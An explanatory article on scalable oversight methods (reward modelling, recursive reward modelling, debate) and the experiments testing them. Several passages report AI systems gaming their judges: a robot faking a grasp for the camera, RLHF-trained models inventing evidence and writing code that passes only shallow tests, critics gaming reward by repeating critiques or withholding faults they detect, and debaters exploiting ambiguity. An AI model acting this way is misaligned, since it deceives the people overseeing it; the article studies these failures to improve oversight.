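# Recursive reward modelling and debate tested on toy games

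## Judging an agent that is stronger than its judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the work may be a long proof, a large program or an answer about a book the supervisor has not read. Recursive reward modelling and debate were both proposed in 2018 for this situation. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants from earlier rounds of training help a person judge the next, more capable system. In debate, two strong systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. Much of the evidence about both methods comes from small, artificial settings such as hidden images, chess and word games. In these settings, the agent is the stronger system whose answer or action is being judged, and the judge is the person or model whose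 verdict decides the outcome.

### Reward modelling

Both proposals respond to a weakness of reward modelling, a way of training an agent on a judge's opinions when nobody can write down a formula for good performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error and needs such a formula, the reward, to score what the agent does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a learned reward could take its place. Their method ran three processes side by side:

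1. The agent acted in its environment, a simulated robot or an Atari game, and adjusted its behaviour to collect as much predicted reward as it could.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks and supplied the reward for the agent's further practice.

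The reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal total rewards, the network predicts a 50% chance that the judge will prefer either one, and a lead of 2.3 raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to about 91%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since a tired judge can make a mistake even when one clip is plainly better.

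The method takes little human time, because the judge sees less than 1% of what the agent does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 verdicts, which a person gave in less than an hour. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to specify, and a reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

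The announcement also reports a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges approved, the reward model learned from their approval, and the agent received the reward. To fix this, the researchers kept the learning method the same and drew thick white lines in the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

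Some failures of this kind lie in the reward model alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari result by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated. A judge who keeps giving verdicts during training can correct the model by marking such behaviour down. This works only if the judge can see the fault, because a judge who makes the same mistake as the reward model will reinforce it with further verdicts.

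Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the problem with human judges. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply the verdicts used in training. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points and approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely improved. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests people tend to run.

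These judges had limited time, and the programming reward was given for passing the two simplest tests, a deliberate imitation of hurried checking. The figures therefore apply to weak judges, who are the relevant case for oversight, and provide little evidence about careful experts with unlimited time.

The worry was still current in November 2026, when Paul Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that training pushes AI systems towards high scores rather than real help, and that the systems are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models.

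### Is checking easier than producing?

Reward modelling can train an agent to do what its judge cannot, provided that judging an outcome takes less effort or insight than producing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that this is true of many tasks. Their example, from the theory of computation, is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which on a map of towns and roads is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. No known method finds such a trip efficiently on every map, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the towns.

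The assumption fails for questions with a yes-or-no answer. The agent outputs a single word, so the judge can check it only by answering the question independently. Leike and colleagues reply that requiring an explanation as well restores the judge's advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to devise. This is plausible for honest explanations but less reassuring for an agent in training, because the question-answering model in Wen and colleagues' experiment supplied an argument with every answer and still became better at making wrong answers persuasive.

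Experiments on language models mostly favour the assumption. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught invented facts to models from four families and found that the models could recognise a fact as true before they could supply it when asked. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on advanced mathematics, three models checked their own solutions and consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. There are exceptions. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact, their models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites work on software testing in which language models were better at writing test checks than at telling which existing checks were correct.

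Even the favourable results only compare a model's ability to check work with its own ability to produce it. They don't test whether a weak judge can check a stronger agent's work, which oversight requires. A beginner may be unable to check a grandmaster's chess plan, even if checking it is easier than devising it.

### Two ways to make a judge weaker

To study this, experimenters need a judge weaker than the agent, and they create the weakness in one of two ways.

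An information gap hides material from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Debaters with the full text argued over the answers and could reveal verified quotations of up to 250 characters per turn. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. Fiction suited the purpose because general knowledge was almost no help. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

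In an ability gap, the judge sees everything the agent sees but reasons less well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) created such a gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They had weaker language models judge a stronger model's arguments on questions in mathematics, logic and science, and hid no text from the judges.

The two gaps call for different kinds of help. A quotation gives the judge some of the missing information, and software can confirm that it is genuine. A judge who cannot follow a proof gains much less from seeing another line of it. Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that experiments should move beyond hidden texts, since superhuman systems are likely to differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge. The information gap is still worth studying because it is part of the real problem. Language models already draw on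 far more text than any supervisor could read.

### Consultancy and judge accuracy

Experimenters also need a baseline for a new protocol, and they usually choose consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single agent, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge can question it before deciding. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues present this as a worst-case variant of RLHF. Experimenters deliberately make the consultant mislead the judge when it is assigned the wrong answer, whereas ordinary RLHF may teach an agent to mislead without anyone instructing it to.

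The usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known right answer. In standard consultancy, a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, no better than guessing. Kenton and colleagues therefore caution that consultancy is probably a weak baseline that other protocols can beat fairly easily. They also report a variant, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions about hidden articles, their consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who simply trusted it would have scored 88%. Judge accuracy of 80% would be a good result in standard consultancy but worse than blind trust in open consultancy. It therefore helps to have a further baseline in which the judge answers without any agent.

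Unlike consultancy, debate lets the judge hear both sides and lets each side answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effects of these two differences with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees what the other has written. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy then comes from rebuttal.

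### Why experimenters use games

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only where somebody knows the right answer, and games provide one. Leike and colleagues point out that an Atari game has a score and a board game ends with a winner, so researchers can tell at once whether a change to the method has helped.

When the true result is known, trials can also run quickly, because a program can replace the human judge. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments this way. Their program looked up the true game score of each clip and returned the verdict a perfect judge would have given, in a fraction of the three to five seconds a person needed. An experimenter can also program a judge with a particular flaw and see how the agent responds to it, which would be hard to arrange with volunteers.

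Games also let experimenters adjust the gap in strength between judge and agent, for example by pairing a strong chess program with a weaker one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the idea to Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. Language models with higher general strength ratings played both roles better, but performance rose more steeply with rating for the villagers, who have to detect the deception. The experiment covered only this configuration of players, so the rates of improvement might differ in another.

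The strength scale in such work is usually the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the standard formula for the score that a player with rating R should expect against an opponent with rating Rₒ:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − Rₒ)/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 points per game. For a player rated 200 points higher, the expected score is about 0.76. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it.

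This is the reward model's formula on a different scale, as Christiano and colleagues note. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to a lead of 2.3 in predicted reward. The calculation needs only wins and losses, so it also works for contests other than chess. Kenton and colleagues rated debaters by how often they persuaded the judge. These Elo ratings measure persuasiveness, but they don't show whether more persuasive debaters also lead judges to the truth.

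Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* tested the formula on about 2.1 million games between players rated 2,000 or higher and found it largely accurate. The formula omits the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points, and it slightly underestimates human players who face much stronger opponents. Among chess programs, it instead overestimates the weaker side.

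## Recursive reward modelling: earlier agents help judge later ones

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for work that a person may be unable to judge without help. Their examples include machine code, a corporate computer network, a folded protein, and a plan to introduce a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects appear only later.

### The procedure

The proposal repeats one step, with a stronger agent each time:

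1. Train agent A₁ by ordinary reward modelling, on a task that the judge can evaluate alone.
2. Let A₁ help the judge evaluate the work of a new agent, A₂, and train A₂ on the resulting verdicts.
3. Let A₂ help the judge evaluate A₃, and carry on in the same way, so that agent Aₖ₋₁ always helps with the evaluation of agent Aₖ.

An assistant might look up background information, summarise a lot of data, solve a sub-problem the judge assigns it, or interpret the internal workings of the agent being evaluated. The judge still gives the verdict, and a reward model still learns to predict it.

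Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel before every verdict would be slow and expensive for a judge, so assistants summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs, though few could write the novel, so reward modelling can train the assistants too. Another example is an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. There, an assistant acts as a peer reviewer, checking that the agent ran the experiments correctly and reported the results accurately, and that the paper is clear, interesting and new.

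Leike and colleagues think it may be better to train all the agents jointly rather than one after another, since an assistant needs practice on the kind of work the later agent produces. The agents could even be copies of one model in different roles.

As the chain grows, the judge does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on assistants. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, and the chief executive gives broad instructions. A judge misled by assistants, like a chief executive misled by reports, can approve bad work without knowing it.

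### Dividing the judging, not the work

In recursive reward modelling, the agent does the whole task in whatever way it likes, and only the evaluation is split up. The novelist agent writes the entire book, while separate assistants look at its plot and its grammar. This is easy to confuse with methods that split up the task itself. When Vika (2018) announced the proposal on the forum LessWrong, in *New safety research agenda*, a commenter asked how it would handle the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, imagining an agent that would split the problem into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 and then add the results. Leike replied that this sounded like a different method, in which a model learns to imitate an expert's reasoning.

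This leaves the agent free to find solutions that no expert would have thought of. But the judge may see only the finished result and learn little about how the agent reached it. Leike and colleagues accept that imitating expert reasoning is meant to produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but doubt that it would always perform well enough to compete.

Leike's reply also explains a formula from the original paper. Suppose one agent proposes a plan x and an assistant answers with the plan's greatest weakness, y. The judge considers the two together and decides whether the plan passes. If φ(x, y) means "the judge passes plan x after seeing objection y", the proposing agent is looking for a plan that makes this statement true:

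∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

In words, there is a plan x that the judge passes whatever objection y is raised. The assistant succeeds if it finds an objection that makes the judge reject the plan. Ordinary reward modelling corresponds to the shorter formula ∃x. φ(x), in which the judge rules on the plan alone. A third level gives ∃x ∀y ∃z. φ(x, y, z), meaning there is a plan x for which every objection y has a good answer z. Following the debate proposal, Leike and colleagues argue that each added level allows the judge, in principle, to settle a harder class of problem.

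Leike pointed out that real verdicts need not be a simple pass or fail. In the same discussion, Christiano called the analogy loose because training does not produce the best possible answer at each step. The formula covers every possible objection, but a real assistant may miss the one that matters, in which case the judge will pass a bad plan.

### An invented chess example

The invented chess position below shows how the levels work. The judge cannot look ahead and only counts pieces at their usual values: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The two sides start with equal points, and an agent playing White is considering three moves. The numbers are White's lead in points, as the judge would count it.

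| White's move | Judge alone | With the assistant's objection | With a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | +3 | −6 | −6 |
| Knight takes pawn | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| King steps aside | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the judge prefers capturing a knight with the queen. An assistant then shows what it considers Black's best reply to each move. After the queen's move, a pawn can capture the queen, so White would gain 3 points and lose 9. After White's other capture, the black queen can take the white knight, so White would gain 1 point and lose 3. The assistant finds no problem with the king move, so the judge now ranks it highest.

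This saves White from losing the queen, but the new ranking is still wrong because one of the objections is bad. If the black queen takes the knight, White's bishop can take the queen and leave White 7 points ahead. A further assistant points this out. The judge should not credit the knight's capture of the pawn with all 7 points, since a sensible opponent would leave the knight alone. If Black has no better reply, the move is worth the pawn it won and becomes the judge's first choice.

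The judge only counts at every stage. Each ranking differs from the last because the assistants show the judge positions further ahead. The agents would be trained in the reverse of their speaking order. A₁, which finds rebuttals, comes first because the judge can check a rebuttal by counting. A₁ then helps the judge train A₂, which finds objections, and A₂ helps train A₃, which proposes moves.

A judge can check an objection more easily in chess than in most real work. The rules of chess determine whether Black's queen can take the knight, but a judge who reads an objection to a business plan must also decide whether the objection is true.

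### What has to hold

The procedure depends on every assisting task being simpler and narrower than the task being evaluated. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this fails. To help judge a plan for dealing with climate change, an assistant may have to answer complex economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about the climate, which leads back to a problem as hard as the original one.

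The assistants' checks must also cover everything that matters. If assistants check a novel's plot and grammar but nobody checks whether it copies another book, the novelist agent has no reason to avoid copying. Leike and colleagues warn that a new agent might push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent list things to check and another point out what the list omits, which helps only if the second agent can recognise the omission. They also suggest judging such lists by real-world results, which could catch omissions that both agents missed but would take longer.

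Errors must not build up, either. A flawed assistant can distort the verdicts used to train the next agent, which then becomes an assistant too. BlueDot, which runs AI courses, gives the example of an evaluator that tends to tell people what they want to hear and so helps train a worse agent at the next level. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes would grow or shrink along the chain. Their suggestions for reducing them include using several agents together and training agents to look for mistakes.

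Leike and colleagues believe that if errors can be kept within bounds, an argument like mathematical induction could justify trusting the whole chain. The argument's premises are that the first agent behaves as intended, and that any agent that does so helps the judge train another that does too. The second premise would have to hold at every level, including those where the judge can no longer check it directly. Researchers have since calculated failure rates for similar chains in simple games.

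### Objections to the proposal

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a version of recursive reward modelling in which one model serves as each of the agents at successive stages of its training. This version also trains the model to avoid behaviour that the assisted judge considers deceptive or catastrophic.

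Hubinger asks what recursive reward modelling would produce if every stage of training worked perfectly. A rival method, in which a model imitates a person who can consult the model, would produce a huge tree of people consulting one another. It is hard to know what such a tree would do, but it contains only people. The tree for recursive reward modelling also contains models that maximise learned rewards, and some of these models might be deceptive. Hubinger therefore calls it "a very open question" whether this tree would act as people want.

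The strength of this objection depends on how far perfect training is a useful guide to real training. A perfect optimiser might tamper with its own reward under almost any training objective, so the same test could count against many methods that behave acceptably in practice. But it is fair to ask for some explanation of what a long chain would do, and neither the formula nor the company analogy provides one.

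One way to rule out deception would be to verify that an agent is myopic, meaning it ignores the later consequences of its actions. But reward modelling can train agents to earn reward over a long task, so overseers might instead have to verify that an agent ignores everything beyond the current task, which Hubinger expects to be considerably harder. If the check fails, agents at different levels may pursue different final results and "jockey for control" of the tree. An assistant might then slant its criticism to steer the judge towards the result it is pursuing.

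Hubinger also sees advantages. People only have to evaluate work, not demonstrate it, and the agents can pursue ideas and long-term strategies that no person would have produced. Reward modelling might also create assistants unusually good at inspecting other models, which would make oversight easier.

In a comment on Vika's post, Christiano placed recursive reward modelling in a wider family of methods called iterated amplification. These methods alternate between making an agent more capable, for example by letting a person use several copies of it, and training a new agent from the result. The hope is that both steps preserve good behaviour. Christiano valued the scheme because it splits a hard problem into two that look easier, but he expected almost all the difficulty to be in one of them.

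The commenter Wei Dai argued that people make sound judgements only in a limited range of situations, and that a powerful agent could change the judge's surroundings until those judgements become unreliable. Leike agreed that this was important but placed it outside the scope of the proposal, which concerns one agent and one user. Wei Dai answered that this problem is hard to separate from the one the proposal addresses, because it is unclear what it means to serve a user whose judgement has failed. Assistants could warn a judge about unfamiliar situations, but the judge would still have to decide whether to believe them.

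In a later comment, collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Leike expected scalable oversight to provide much, but not all, of what is needed to align AI systems that do alignment research at roughly human level. The other core pieces would include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and adversarial testing.

### Do critiques help people judge?

The easiest part of the proposal to test is whether an assistant's criticism improves a person's judgement. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Half of the summaries came with eight critiques written by the model, which the person could use, edit or ignore.

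People with this help found about 50% more faults and took little extra time. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without help, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6.

More criticism is useful only if it is correct, and a list of plausible complaints might lead people to report faults that aren't there. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Assisted judges found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for judges working alone. The writers of the summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so assisted judges found more faults with little loss of accuracy.

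The results were weaker in an earlier trial, in which people chose the better of two answers, the kind of verdict that reward models usually learn from. Human-written critiques improved their choices, but any effect of model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The models also seemed to recognise faults that they did not mention in their critiques. A model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a summary was flawed was a better guide to quality than its written critiques, and this gap did not close as models grew. Such an assistant might therefore detect a fault without reporting it to the judge.

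Summaries are fairly easy to judge, and people needed at most about ten minutes for each. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to a harder task, the review of computer code written by ChatGPT. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, by reward modelling:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and wrote down what was wrong.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code.
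3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic trained against it.

The planted bugs served the same purpose as the known result of a game. A contractor who had inserted a bug could easily tell whether a critique had found it. When the researchers trained critics without planted bugs, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and the critics performed much worse.

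The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. Contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. The model also caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely outperform the model, since the reviewers were typical contractors and not the best available.

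CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much like the bad objection in the chess example. Models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones too, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training. People working with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer false bugs than the critic did by itself. Reviewers often deleted the critic's comments, which suggests that a person can filter out some bad objections without another assistant.

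The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference may come from which answers the critic flagged, so the comparison does not measure how much a critique improves a person's judgement of the same answer.

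### How far anyone has run the recursion

No published experiment appears to have run the full procedure over several levels, with each newly trained agent helping to judge the next. Saunders and colleagues called their study a preliminary test for two-step recursive reward modelling. They showed that critiques lead to better verdicts but did not train a summariser on those verdicts. McAleese and colleagues likewise trained a critic but not a programmer. They thought the ideal test would compare coding agents trained with and without assisted verdicts, but found it too expensive. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases, which could make the trained agent worse even if reviewers caught more bugs.

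The closest precedent may be a 2021 project on summarising books, which Saunders and colleagues classify as a variant of recursive reward modelling. A model summarised short sections and then summarised those summaries, and people used the earlier summaries to judge the later ones. The project had several levels, but it divided the work itself as well as the judging.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested several levels of criticism without training agents at each one. They first gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions. Some people answered directly, others answered after reading two earlier answers, and others also read critiques of those answers, or critiques of the critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the successive levels.

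Part of this gain comes from having more people work on each question. A single judgement at the last level draws on about as much work as seven direct answers. A majority vote among direct answers reached 86% with the same amount of work, so criticism added about 8 percentage points in mathematics. On an English reading test, a vote among first-level critiques did about as well as a critique of critiques for the same total effort.

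The results were less encouraging when people judged answers and critiques from an AI model. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone scored 44%. They scored 69% with two answers from the larger of the two models tested, 70% with critiques as well, and 66% when critiques of those critiques were added. The model alone answered 63% correctly, so most of the improvement came from seeing its answers. The drop at the last level is about three questions in 64, too few to show that the extra level did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. With the smaller model, scores also fell slightly at the last level in both mathematics and English.

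Fixed models also avoid a problem that would arise in the full procedure, where assistants are trained for reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes attempts to train a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the score depended on how many of the human reviewer's points the model covered, the model learned to write too many critiques, and its results on standard tests got worse. A more balanced score worked for longer, but the model eventually learned to repeat identical critiques. Its reward for critiques kept rising while its reward for correct final verdicts fell. The researchers then made the scoring system check for repetition, which they could do only because someone had noticed the fault.

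*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) rewards the critic when its verdict on a final answer matches the known truth, which makes the reward harder to exploit in this way. This can produce useful assistants for problems with known answers. But the method involves no weak judge, so it doesn't test whether such an assistant would help a person judge work whose correct answer isn't known in advance.

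## Debate: how a novice could referee two experts

The assistants in recursive reward modelling are usually weaker than the agent they help evaluate. Debate instead gives the agent an opponent of equal strength and rewards that opponent for exposing the agent's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), six months before recursive reward modelling appeared.

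### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, two agents, usually called Alice and Bob, compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent gains exactly what the other loses, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

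Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour the agent that said the most useful true thing. The debate is needed only in training. Afterwards, a user can stop the game at step 2 and take an agent's answer.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when either of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It should not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport.

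Each reply attacks the previous point, so the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. An agent that changes its answer partway through, say to Hawaii, loses. This keeps debates short and lets a judge who can only compare two destinations find the best of hundreds. If Alice names anything but the best, Bob can name a better one and win.

All this depends on the claim that, in the debate game, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy for both agents, since a liar faces an opponent who is rewarded for exposing the lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. Their rules at least don't force either debater to lie, because both can give the right answer and compete to explain it better, whereas a consultant may have to defend a wrong answer.

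The judge has no independent test of honesty, so if both agents could be rewarded for being honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and share the reward. The zero-sum rule removes the incentive to cooperate in this way.

### What a Go novice can judge

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. If it recommends a move, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can play the strongest reply it can find, and the two copies can play on until the game ends. The novice then counts the score. If the side that made the original move wins, the novice has evidence that the move was good, even without understanding any of the moves.

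The true value of a move depends on every way the game could continue. These continuations form a tree that branches at each turn, and with just ten options per turn, ten turns produce ten billion different games. The two programs show the novice one path through this tree. If both always choose their best option, that path ends in the result of perfect play, because each program passed over other branches only when they offered it nothing better.

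The path is poor evidence when the players are weaker. Suppose Alice makes a bad move, and only one of Bob's fifty possible replies exposes the mistake. A strong Bob finds that reply and wins, but a Bob who picks at random misses it 98% of the time, and the judge will probably see the bad move win. If Alice plays weakly, she may instead lose from a good position, which makes a sound move look bad.

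Irving and colleagues propose using the same neural network for both debaters, which makes them equally strong. One side may still benefit from speaking first or last, but researchers can measure and correct for this advantage, for example by running each debate twice with the roles swapped. Equally strong debaters can still play badly, since two equal beginners will overlook the same refutation. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), acknowledges that self-play had worked well for Go but that no theory guaranteed it would lead debaters to the best strategy or to true statements.

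Go also has a clear end, after which nobody disputes the score. In a debate between people, one more statement might always change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still swinging at the end, the method isn't working.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities by analogy with computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. For a question of size n, the number of steps such an algorithm takes grows like n² or n³, whereas for an exponential algorithm it grows like 2ⁿ, doubling each time n increases by one. They then ask which questions the polynomial-time judge can settle with different amounts of help.

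| What the judge hears | Class of problems | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | P | The judge can work out the answer |
| One agent's proposed solution | NP | The judge can check a solution |
| A solution and an objection | Σ₂P | Some solution survives every objection |
| A long exchange | PSPACE | A computer with limited memory could find the answer, given enough time |

The formula ∃x ∀y. φ(x, y), which Leike and colleagues used for a plan and its objections, belongs in the third row. PSPACE covers every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly and the debate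 may last a polynomial number of turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how a simple judge can settle such a large question. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must divide the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses the half whose count he believes is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single number remains.

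| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | None: the judge tests the number |

Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her previous claim, so if that claim is false, at least one of the counts is too, and Bob can choose that half. Here she ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and awards the game to Bob after four additions and one primality test. If Alice had given the correct total and the correct count for each half, she would have been right about the final number whichever halves Bob chose. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion takes about thirty rounds.

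### P versus NP after October 2026

The lower rows of the ladder differ only if finding a solution is harder than checking one. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time judge can find any solution it can check, and a debate with a fixed number of turns adds nothing. Whether P equals NP is still open as of December 2026, but a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October.

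The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver must set n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving it needs time that grows like 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted this with a new algorithm and a computer-checked proof. A blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the main factor in the running time as

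2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But the running time still outgrows every polynomial, so the algorithm does not show that P equals NP. It also makes no difference to anyone solving these puzzles today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

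The debate theorem still holds because it did not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation of that hypothesis removes one reason to think that solving a 3-SAT puzzle takes exponentially longer than checking a solution. The analogy only requires checking to be much easier than solving, which may still be true.

### What the theorem assumes

The judge in the theorem follows a fixed algorithm and never makes a mistake, while the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues stress that the result is only an analogy, and they don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The one machine-learning experiment in their paper had a program judge handwritten digits from a few pixels, so it could not show how well people would judge arguments.

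A human judge might reject a true premise because it contradicts something they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who have judged well before. Judges may also have to rule on matters they don't understand. In a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, one debater might name the line with the first mistake, and the dispute might narrow to a single inference full of unfamiliar terms. A careful novice could sometimes still tell from the form of the sentences whether the conclusion follows, but Irving and colleagues admit that this idea will leave readers uneasy.

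The halving method can also fail when a question involves chance. It can settle what a simulation will do after a huge number of steps if each step has only one possible outcome. But in a weather forecast, for example, Alice can choose a sequence of random events that are each plausible but almost never occur together. Bob then can't point to any single false step.

The most serious problem is the assumption of unlimited computing power. To challenge Alice in the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range she has miscounted. This is easy for sixteen numbers, but for a range that extends to a 200-digit number, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so a Bob with realistic computing power would have to guess.

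### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. At first the dishonest debaters won with tricks that a change in the rules could prevent. Some used an ambiguous phrase and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination. Researchers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

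Another trick was to exploit the all-or-nothing verdict by overstating confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts the chance at 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, so that the overconfident debater's large loss in the other 2% of cases outweighs its small gains.

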